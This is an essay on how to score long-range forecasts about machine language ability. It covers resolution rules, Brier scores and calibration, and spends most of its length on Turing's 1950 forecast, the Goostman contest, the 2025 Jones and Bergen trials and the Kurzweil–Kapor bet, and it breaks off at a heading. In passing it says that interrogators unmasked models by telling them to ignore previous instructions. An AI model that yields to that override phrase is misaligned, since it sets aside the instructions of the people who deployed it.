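# Scoring Long-Range Forecasts About Language Models Made Before Transformers

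## What a forecast needs before it can be scored

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next character or word of a text. It can also write, by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text. Between 1950 and 2017, long before such programs wrote well, researchers, inventors and users of internet forums predicted that machines would converse, translate, write essays and predict text. The outcomes of many of those predictions are now known. Scoring a forecast means using a stated rule to compare it with what happened, and the result often depends as much on the rule as on the forecast.

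For much of that period, the working language models were tables of counts. A program counted how often each word in a large body of text followed the two or three words before it, then turned the counts into probabilities. Anything further back had no effect. In the 2010s researchers got better results from recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a running numerical summary of what came before. The summary lost detail over long passages, so the output tended to be fluent for a sentence or two and then drift. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, which can draw directly on all the earlier words in a passage. In late 2026 these models hold long conversations, translate, write essays and working software, and prove theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades.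 For most old forecasts about language, the remaining questions are when machines reached the predicted ability and whether the forecast was definite enough to score.

### The parts of a forecast

A grader can score a forecast only if it states a task, a resolution rule (the test that decides whether the forecast counts as true), a date, a probability, and any conditions. This invented forecast can't be scored because it leaves these parts vague: "Before long, computers that understand language will probably be part of ordinary life, provided that research keeps its funding."

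The task is unclear because "understand language" could mean obeying a spoken command, translating a contract or explaining a joke, and machines may learn to do these decades apart. Small changes in the task can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. In the same survey, the date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116.

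A forecast needs a resolution rule even when everyone agrees that the task is answering questions about a newspaper article. Without that rule, one grader might accept 60 right answers in 100, another might want the score of a careful adult, and a third might hold that no program understands anything, whatever it answers. "Part of ordinary life" is ambiguous in the same way. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) discusses a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. He points out that it comes true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

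The forecast can't be proved wrong, because "before long" sets no deadline. "Probably" could mean 55% or 95%, and a miss should count much more heavily against a forecast of 95%. Funding rises and falls, and the condition doesn't specify how much is enough, so the forecaster can always blame a miss on funding. (If a condition plainly isn't met, the forecast is void, neither right nor wrong.) Two graders would agree on the result of this version: "By the end of 2015, a program on public sale will correctly answer at least 80 of 100 questions about that month's newspaper articles, set by an examiner who has never seen the program. The probability is 70%. The forecast is void if no company offers a program for the test."

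The repaired version is now falsifiable, meaning some possible observation would show it to be false. Undated claims can often be settled in only one direction. "Machines will one day translate poetry well" can be confirmed but never refuted, because it sets no deadline. One good machine would refute "Machines will never translate poetry well", but no amount of waiting could confirm it. Adding a date to either claim makes it possible to judge it true or false once that date arrives.

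Old predictions can rarely be scored as written, so someone has to restate them first. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, recommend restating a prediction as a claim about observable behaviour. One of their examples is the philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that artificial intelligence is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a mathematical statement that refers indirectly to itself. They replace this with the claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with it. The new claim can be checked and is more likely to be true, but it rules out far less than Lucas's did. Whoever restates a prediction decides how hard the test will be, and Armstrong and Sotala warn against using that freedom to help a favoured argument or hurt a disliked one.

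### Trends, capabilities and the links between them

A trend forecast is a prediction that a measured quantity, such as error or cost, will keep following a stated path. A capability forecast is a prediction that machines will be able to do a named task, usually by a given date. A link claim, which connects the two, is a claim that a system has a certain ability if it reaches a certain measurement or passes a certain test.

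Chess provides an example of each. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig made a trend forecast in their 1995 textbook, as *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) recounts. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and predicted that a program would pass the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon made a capability forecast in 1957, that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. For a link claim, Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI predictions, quotes a history of the field which says the first AI researchers believed that whoever found the essence of great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect.

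The trend forecast was right to the year. The capability forecast correctly predicted the event, but it happened thirty years later than forecast. The link claim was wrong, because the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997 could do nothing of note except play chess.

Someone may correctly predict how fast speech recognition errors will fall but be wrong about what low error will bring. A grader who doesn't separate the two claims will give credit in the wrong place. Trend forecasts, like the first claim, are the easiest to score because the measurement itself settles them. Link claims, which connect a measurement to an ability, are the hardest because they seldom have a date and people can keep disputing whether the machine "really" has the ability long after the measurement is in.

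Armstrong and Sotala draw a related distinction between grind and insight. Grind is progress through steady work and money, which people forecast fairly well. Their best example is Moore's law on the growth of computing power. Insight needs an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example in 2012 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then more than 150 years old. Mathematicians would hesitate to predict when it would be proved. A forecaster in 1970 who expected fluent machines was partly extrapolating computing power and partly guessing when people would come up with ideas that did not yet exist.

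### How to put a number on it

The simplest score is the hit rate. If 12 of 40 forecasts came true by their dates, the hit rate is 30%. It doesn't reflect how sure the forecaster was, and the grader has to decide how to treat near misses. Simon's forecast pointed to 1967. A strict grader would count nothing after the end of that year, while a lenient one might allow a margin of 30% of the waiting time on either side and count a computer champion in any year from 1964 to 1970.

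For forecasts with probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. A forecaster who gives 90%, 70% and 20% to three events, of which only the first happens, misses the outcomes by 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The squares of these gaps are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, so the score is their average, 0.18.

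The squaring has a purpose. Imagine a forecaster who privately believes that a good translation program has a 70% chance of appearing by some date. Under a rule that charged the plain gap, without the square, an honest "70%" would cost 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average, while announcing "100%" would cost only 0.30. The forecaster does better by exaggerating. With the square, honesty costs 0.21 and "100%" still costs 0.30. In general, if q is the real belief and p the announced one, the expected Brier score is

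q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Without one, the numbers on record are not what people believed, and there is little point in grading them. The popular list of prescient quotations is about as improper as a rule can get. It gives credit for hits and charges nothing for misses, so the best strategy is to predict everything.

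Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, a grader sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability and compares each group with its result:

C = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (pₖ − fₖ)²

where nₖ is the number of forecasts at probability pₖ and fₖ is the share of them that came true. If 20 forecasts at 80% produce 12 events, the real frequency is 60% and that group contributes a squared gap of 0.04. If 10 forecasts at 30% produce 3 events, the gap there is zero, and C for the whole set is (20 × 0.04 + 10 × 0) / 30, or about 0.027. One forecast on its own has no calibration to speak of, which matters for famous single predictions.

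Good calibration is also cheap if the questions are easy. Muehlhauser's example is a person who says, with 50% confidence, that a fair coin will land heads. Hence the need for a baseline, a simple forecast of the same questions against which to measure skill:

Skill = 1 − B / B₀

where B₀ is the baseline's Brier score. The forecaster with 0.18 has a skill of 0.28 against a baseline that always says 50%. Against a gloomier baseline that gives every event 30%, which would have scored 0.22 on the same three events, the skill drops to 0.19. The forecaster has not changed, so a skill figure means nothing until the grader names the baseline.

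For forecasts that came true late, a useful measure is the ratio of actual to predicted waiting time:

R = (year it happened − year of forecast) / (year predicted − year of forecast)

Simon's chess forecast has R = 40/10 = 4, and the 1995 textbook extrapolation has R = 1. The 30% margin described above accepts any R between 0.7 and 1.3. A ratio treats a three-year slip as worse on a three-year forecast than on a thirty-year one, which seems right. But it can be calculated only after the event has happened. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 that is still unfulfilled in 2026 has no ratio yet, only a lower bound of 3.6. An average that leaves out such cases will make the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

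### Seven obstacles, and how many apply to language

These formulas need inputs that old forecasts mostly lack. Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and concluded in 2019 that we can learn little from past exercises, for seven reasons. The wording is often too vague, and the facts needed to check a forecast may be missing. Forecasters seldom put numbers on their confidence, and there is usually no baseline. Incentives for accuracy are weak or unclear. Few studies can show what made some forecasts better than others, and it is uncertain whether past exercises resemble the forecasts a grantmaker needs.

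Vagueness makes forecasts about language very hard to score. One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 forecast that by 2000 there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which could mean anything from a chess program to a universal genius. He still counts a vague forecast as decidable if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Progress since 2017 has made many claims about language decidable in this way. For example, "Machines will translate between languages" is true in 2026 on almost any reading. But it is still unclear when the claim became true, because a lenient reader and a strict one will pick different years.

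Missing probabilities are as much of a problem here as anywhere. Even the earliest known survey of experts on human-level AI, which covered 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, seems not to have included a question about how confident they were. Baselines are scarce too. Nobody, it seems, polled ordinary educated people in 1960 on whether machines would translate by 1980, so we can't tell how bold the experts were by comparison. Trend forecasts are the exception, since a grader can extend the earlier data in a straight line and see whether the forecaster did better. Forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate. A scientist quoted in a magazine in 1970 faced no penalty for being wrong about 2000, and Muehlhauser could find no sign that the people who made or funded even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them.

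Forecasts about language technology are easier to check against the facts than many other long-range forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, could verify only 435 of 761 forecasts that were otherwise fit to assess, and some of those referred to things that no longer existed or were no longer in use, such as Yugoslavia or gross national product. A grader can check a forecast about what language models can do in 2026 by giving a model the task and reading its answer. Forecasts for past dates are harder to check, because the grader has to rely on surviving records to find out, for example, whether any program could summarise an article in 2000.

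We can score a single forecast without knowing why it succeeded or failed, but not knowing weakens claims about which kind of forecaster to trust. In Mullins's data, forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time and forecasts from expert opinion 16%, but practically all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A bad year, a bad questionnaire or unusually wild questions could therefore explain the gap.

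Muehlhauser's last worry, about relevance, is specific to grantmaking, and for language forecasts relevance is partly a strength. Sarma and colleagues complain that AI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts for testing calibration, and language is one of the few areas where a fair number of long-range AI forecasts have come due.

### What earlier graders found

Several researchers have nevertheless graded large batches of technology forecasts. They report success rates from 14% to about 80%, and differences in their scoring rules probably explain much of the spread.

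*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared predicted dates with real ones, using the 30% margin. According to the summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. Wrong dates were too early as often as too late. Fye and colleagues also found that expert opinion produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were most accurate on timing. The chess case fits this pattern, since Simon predicted the event correctly and the people who used the graph got the timing right.

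The steep fall beyond ten years may not be general. Mullins, a co-author of the 2013 study, applied the same margin to long-range forecasts from 16 documents on technology, population, energy, the economy and other subjects. The success rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20. The success rates may be similar partly because the margin grows with the horizon, from a three-year window for a five-year forecast to an 18-year window for a 30-year forecast. Mullins reports that forecasts at all these horizons beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work, did not find its model of random guessing convincing.

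Using the margin also means reading a capability forecast as a claim that something will happen around a certain year, so an event that comes much too early counts as a failure. Most people who forecast a capability "by 2000" would regard its arrival in 1985 as a success.

Two assessments of the 1964 RAND study show how much the scoring rule matters. Mullins put the study's success rate at 16%. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short article for RAND, Bauman (2020) wrote that many of the predictions had come true, including automated language translators. Both accounts can be correct, because Bauman gave no scoring rule and did not consider whether the predictions had come true on time.

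*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) evaluates one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in a 1967 book, had called very likely by 2000. Eight judges with scientific backgrounds rated each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% passed overall, but the share was about 80% for computers and communication, which is the most encouraging figure for computing.

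That 80% is weaker evidence than it looks. The best-rated items included "Pervasive business use of computers", which is much broader than a useful forecast about machine translation would be. The judges differed greatly in how many items they passed, and the graders of Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions also disagreed. The judges knew how the century had turned out, so they were prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome more foreseeable than it was. Muehlhauser (2016) observes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same hundred items were, so there is no baseline.

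Kahn and Wiener gave some indication of their confidence, which makes a rough Brier score possible. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser's preferred reading is that they expected that share of the items to come true. If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45% of the items happened, their Brier score is 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item 50%. On a milder reading, in which "very likely" meant about 75%, the score is still 0.34. Their hit rate on computing looks impressive, but their probabilities look badly overconfident across the whole list.

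Kott and Perconti used more lenient rules and reported higher scores. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from publications of the 1990s and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them. A technology counted if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if no army had adopted it, and partial credit was available. Average accuracy was 0.76 in the journal version, with forecasts about information technologies scoring well above those about physical ones. Before grading, Kott and Perconti discarded statements too vague to assess, which removed the worst forecasts from the sample. They also turned hedged statements ("it is possible, if sufficient progress is made") into flat assertions, so forecasters were graded on claims they had been careful not to make.

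In three of these studies, forecasts about computing or information did better than the rest. Fye and colleagues could not explain the pattern from their data. The pattern gives some reason to expect forecasts about language to do better than forecasts about human hibernation, for example, which was among the worst-rated items of 1967. It doesn't show how much better, because predicting that computers will spread mostly means predicting steady, incremental progress.

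### Who gets into the collection, and who is still waiting

All of these rates describe the forecasts that somebody happened to collect. Armstrong and Sotala's collection, the best known about AI, contains 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer in a survey, so a poll of dozens of people could count as much as one remark to a journalist. He also included predictions of AI slightly below human level, or far above it, without adjusting their dates.

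A third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, and the non-experts' share was similar (13 of 33). Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that conclusion to a mistake in how they had built and read a spreadsheet. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed and noted that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public. After further corrections, 65 of the original 95 predictions remained in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, and the median predicted year was still 2030.

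Cleaning the data does not remove the selection problem. In his 2016 study of AI predictions, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who collected the predictions moved in some of the same circles. They found only three individual predictions made from 1971 to 1992. Most early papers on AI contain no predicted dates, and Muehlhauser thinks it is possible that sceptics were common but had less reason to write down their doubts. If so, the record makes the field look more excitable than it was.

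The 1972 survey supports him a little, since only 27% of the computer scientists surveyed expected human-level systems within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

Retelling can also distort famous predictions. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and other researchers disputed the rest of the article. A grader who marks that forecast as a miss may be scoring a claim that came from the journalist.

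The last problem is that, until an event happens, the only forecasts that can have come due are the ones that were too early. Of Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions, 15 had already failed when they wrote. Reading this as 15 failures and no successes would be a mistake, and counting the other 80 as misses because human-level AI had not arrived would be a worse one. Suppose ten people in 2000 predict the same event, one for 2010, one for 2015, and so on to 2055, and that it will in fact happen in 2040. A grader in 2026 finds that four of the dates have passed without the event. The hit rate is zero, although the forecast for 2040 is exactly right.

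For tasks that machines have already mastered, a grader can overcount successes. A forecast that something will happen by 2050 can come true before then but cannot fail before then, so a grader who includes every "resolved" forecast will collect early successes from the long-dated ones and no failures. It is safer to choose forecasts by due date before looking at outcomes, and to report early arrivals separately, as the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait. If someone said in 2016 that the most likely year for a task was 2050, and machines did it in 2024, the ratio is 8/34, or about 0.24, and counting the forecast as a success would hide an error of 26 years.

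## Turing's 1950 forecast of machine conversation

The British mathematician Alan Turing made one of the earliest dated forecasts about machines and language, and it is more definite than most later ones. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked how often the interrogator would decide wrongly if a machine took the man's place. On the usual interpretation, known as the three-party Turing test, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. In the simpler two-party version, the interrogator talks to one hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine.

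Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The forecast is met if interrogators are wrong in at least 30% of games. They would be wrong in 50% if they couldn't tell the machine from a person and had to guess.

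The forecast specifies a task, a numerical test, a date and a hardware condition, but it gives no probability, only "I believe", so a grader can't give it a Brier score. "Average interrogator" is vague, because students, computer scientists and passers-by may differ in how well they spot a machine. "Possible to programme" covers programs that somebody could have written but nobody did, though in practice a grader can only judge by the programs that people built.

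### The score at 2000

Most commentators hold that the forecast had failed by 2000, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that "about fifty years" does not mean exactly fifty. But Turing immediately went on to describe how things would be "at the end of the century", and later in the paper he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until then and doing the experiment.

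Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, judged the forecast disconfirmed. He cited the results of the 2000 Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which chatbots try to pass as people, and saw no serious contender likely to emerge soon. Even in 2008, the contest's best program fooled only 3 of 12 judges (25%), according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*, which left it one judge short of Turing's threshold.

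### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. Thirty judges each tested five programs, one at a time, by holding two simultaneous five-minute conversations, one with the program and one with a person. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of the 30 judges (33%) that it was human. The organisers counted anything above 30% as a pass, and the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

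Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, disagreed, as Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports. He argued that 30% was Turing's guess about the year 2000, not a pass mark, and that a test of human-level intelligence would need much longer conversations. He also objected that the persona gave the program an excuse for communicating badly. Shanahan added that if such results count, a machine had already passed in 1972, when a chatbot called PARRY convinced 48% of psychiatrists that it was a person with schizophrenia.

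The first two objections matter little to whether Turing's forecast came true, because the forecast specifies five minutes and 30%, though they are good reasons to deny that Goostman had human-level intelligence. The persona is a more serious problem, since a judge will excuse answers from a foreign child that would reveal a supposed adult to be a machine. Goostman's creator, Vladimir Veselov, said the boy's age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything.

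The result was also fragile. If Goostman had fooled nine of the 30 judges instead of ten, it would have scored exactly 30% and missed the organisers' mark. The sampling error on 10 out of 30 is about 17 percentage points either way. Goostman had come close in 2012, with 29.17%, according to the blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* When several programs keep entering contests, one of them is likely to pass a threshold close to their usual scores by luck eventually.

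### A pass with a wider margin

Stronger evidence came in March 2025, when *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two randomised three-party trials. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), added a longer replication.

The trials used 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages each.

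Jones and Bergen tested three large language models and, for comparison, ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A basic prompt for the language models explained that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, and included background such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt added instructions to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had picked that persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human.

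| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Whether these results count as a pass depends on the resolution rule, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three in use. If a machine must win 30% of its games, as in Turing's forecast, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa pass overall with either prompt. If it must do better than chance, GPT-4.5 with the persona passes in both groups, and LLaMa with the persona passes only among the Prolific participants. The third rule requires interrogators to be wrong as often as in the original game, played with a man and a woman. Jones and Bergen did not run that game, but a man would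 have to fool interrogators more than 73% of the time to outdo GPT-4.5.

The choice of interrogator matters as well. With the basic prompt, both models clear Turing's line among the Prolific participants and miss it among the undergraduates, who could quiz each other about campus life. (This dependence on the judge is one reason some researchers preferred to measure text prediction instead.)

ELIZA's score shows that 30% is a low threshold. The 1960s program won 20 of its 73 games against Prolific participants, and two more wins would have put it above 30%. However, some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. That reasoning would have made little sense in 2000, so the result doesn't show that ELIZA could have fulfilled the forecast by then.

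Critics of the Goostman result might object to the persona here too. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, which seems right for Turing's forecast. Turing predicted that people would be able to *program* a computer to play well, and writing a prompt is a way of programming one. Unlike Goostman, GPT-4.5 also exceeded the 30% threshold overall without a persona.

The interrogators asked less demanding questions than Turing imagined. His sample questions asked for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In the trials, 61% of games included small talk and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They were also unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test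 measures how humanlike a machine seems and doesn't directly test intelligence. That weakens the usual claim that a machine which does well at the game can think, but it doesn't affect the forecast, which concerns only how often interrogators will be right.

### Longer conversations

Five minutes gives an interrogator little time to expose a machine. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for longer conversations, with voice and video as well as text. It cites an experiment with longer games in which interrogators correctly identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in 9 of 10 trials. That is a small sample, and GPT-4 is older than GPT-4.5, but the objection to five-minute games is reasonable, since interrogators in the five-minute games against LLaMa were more accurate when the game lasted longer.

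Jones and Bergen tested this point directly in a replication with 205 new participants from Prolific, making all 396 games last a full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. The extra time helped people spot ELIZA, but they still could not reliably spot the language models. The replication does not show how well experts, people rewarded for being right, or anyone given several hours would do.

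A newer study, *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), had 1,904 people judge answers by humans and GPT-4, and 1,920 judge answers by humans and GPT-5. Both models also served as judges. Each person judged only once, using answers collected in advance, so the study is not a trial of Turing's game.

### How late, and how large

If the trials of 2025 are the first convincing success, the ratio of actual to predicted waiting time is 75/50, or 1.5. If Goostman's result counts, which rested on the votes of a few judges at the Royal Society, the ratio is 64/50, or 1.28. A 30% margin gives a fifty-year forecast made in 1950 a window from 1985 to 2015, so a grader can mark Turing's forecast as a success only if they accept Goostman.

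Turing assumed a storage capacity of 10⁹. He defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which is the number of bits it can hold, so 10⁹ means a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. That is roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer of 1950, which held about 165,000 bits. The hardware forecast came true by 2000, when an ordinary desktop computer had about 125 megabytes of working memory and a far larger hard disk.

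Turing also meant 10⁹ bits as an estimate of what the game requires, writing that he would be surprised if it took more. That is about half of what he thought the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up 6.5 × 10¹² bits, about 6,500 times Turing's figure. At four bits each, they would still take up about 1,600 times his figure.

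Turing's forecast was less accurate about speed. He thought machines probably didn't need to run any faster than they did in 1950. LLaMa does about 800 billion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word that it writes. At a million operations per second, much faster than any computer of 1950, it would take more than nine days to write each one.

These figures describe the method that worked, but a much smaller program might also be enough. The only system in Jones and Bergen's table that certainly fits in 125 megabytes is ELIZA, which fell short. Turing was more accurate about method. He calculated that about sixty people might write the program by hand in fifty years, called for a faster approach, and suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. Language models likewise get their abilities from training rather than hand-written rules.

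### Would anyone object to "thinking machines"?

Turing made a second forecast in the same paragraph. He believed that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This forecast is about how people speak and think, so machines' results in the game can't show whether it came true.

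This forecast is about how people talk, so a poll is the right tool for scoring it, although Turing said at the start of the paper that it would be absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think. A pollster in 2000 could have asked a sample of university graduates whether they would expect an argument if they told colleagues that a computer was thinking. The forecast might count as true if fewer than one in five said yes. Without such a poll, a grader could search newspapers and textbooks from around 2000, check whether writers put "thinking" in quotation marks when they applied it to computers, and count how often others disputed the word.

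The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it plausible that by 2000 one could, "in many quarters", speak of the possibility of machines' thinking without expecting contradiction. This is weaker than Turing's claim, since many people who accept that a machine could think would deny that any existing machine does. Everyday speech is also poor evidence that his forecast came true. People don't object when someone says a slow computer is "thinking", because they don't take it literally.

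Taken literally, the forecast looks wrong for 2000 and doubtful even much later. An Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry recent enough to discuss ChatGPT-4 lists, among the standard objections to Turing's test, that generative AI will soon pass it "despite not thinking". People who make that objection would contradict anyone who said those machines think.

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* links the two forecasts by saying that machines would become generally accepted as thinkers by answering questions in a human-like way. If so, the second forecast implicitly depended on machines succeeding at the game by about 2000, which they did not do.

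### The bet on a harder test

Turing expected machines to take much longer to pass a stricter version of his test. In a January 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), he predicted that no machine would pass an unrestricted test for at least 100 years, or until 2052 at the earliest.

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that no machine would pass a Turing test of this harder kind by 2029. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for many other predictions with specific dates, took the other side. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet and has its terms on record as *Bet 1*. The $20,000 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

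Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that a machine would have to communicate at least as competently as a person, and that people draw on bodies, emotions and lived experience that a computer lacks. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil argued that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain and that the research was accelerating. The language models that now do well in Turing tests learned mostly from text, and building them did not require reverse-engineering a brain, so if Kurzweil wins the bet, he may have predicted the date correctly for the wrong reason.

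*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules that the two men agreed on. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third chooses three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils separately by text message for two hours, so a trial includes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils may all invent a life history.

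The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. A computer can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose that two judges call it human, but the three rank it 2, 3 and 2, while the foils' median ranks are 4, 3 and 1. The computer fails because its median rank of 2 is higher than only one foil's.

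These rules require much more than Turing's forecast did. A machine that fools each judge with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, would fool at least two out of three only about 22% of the time, even without the ranking requirement. GPT-5 with the persona prompt has done far better than Turing's forecast required, in conversations three times as long, but this can still leave the bet undecided. The bet gives each judge eight times as long as that with each candidate, and the committee can choose judges who know the weaknesses of language models. GPT-5's 59% against people recruited online is therefore weak evidence of how it would do under the bet's rules.

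Kurzweil found Goostman lacking and did not treat it as a winner. He posted a transcript of a conversation with the program and expected a long period of dubious claims. As of December 2026, the bet is still open. At one point, 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance of a pass under the bet's rules. A machine may already be able to pass, but Kurzweil can't win until somebody organises a session, and anyone who calls one before the final session in 2029 has to raise the money for it.

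### Verdicts

In the table below, the strict reading is based on each forecast's exact words and date. The lenient reading uses the most generous reasonable meaning and applies the 30% margin. The conditional reading includes any condition the claim depends on.

| Claim | Strict | Lenient | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2000, interrogators are right at most 70% of the time after five minutes (1950) | False: no known program did it by then | True if Goostman counts (2014); otherwise too late (2025) | False: computers in 2000 had the storage, so the forecast isn't void |
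| About 10⁹ bits of storage is enough for the game (1950) | Not shown: LLaMa is about 6,500 times larger | Possible, if a program as simple as Goostman counts | Open until a program of that size succeeds convincingly |
| By 2000, people can speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction (1950) | Probably false | True, if talk of the possibility is enough | Void, if it depended on success at the game |
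| An unrestricted test takes at least 100 years (1952) | Open until 2052, unless a machine passes sooner | True: no machine passed before 2022, where the margin begins | Same as strict: no condition stated |
| A machine passes under the bet's rules by the end of 2029 (2002) | Open | Open: passes in shorter tests don't count | Open: somebody has to hold a session |

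## Three forecasts about machine translation, 1954 to 1981

The three forecasts about machine translation took very different forms. In 1954 a linguist promised results within about five years. In 1960 a critic argued that fully automatic translation of high quality was impossible. In 1981 a Japanese committee published numerical targets for vocabulary, accuracy and cost. All three concern roughly the same task, so most of the differences in how well they can be scored come from their form.

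### The promise of 1954

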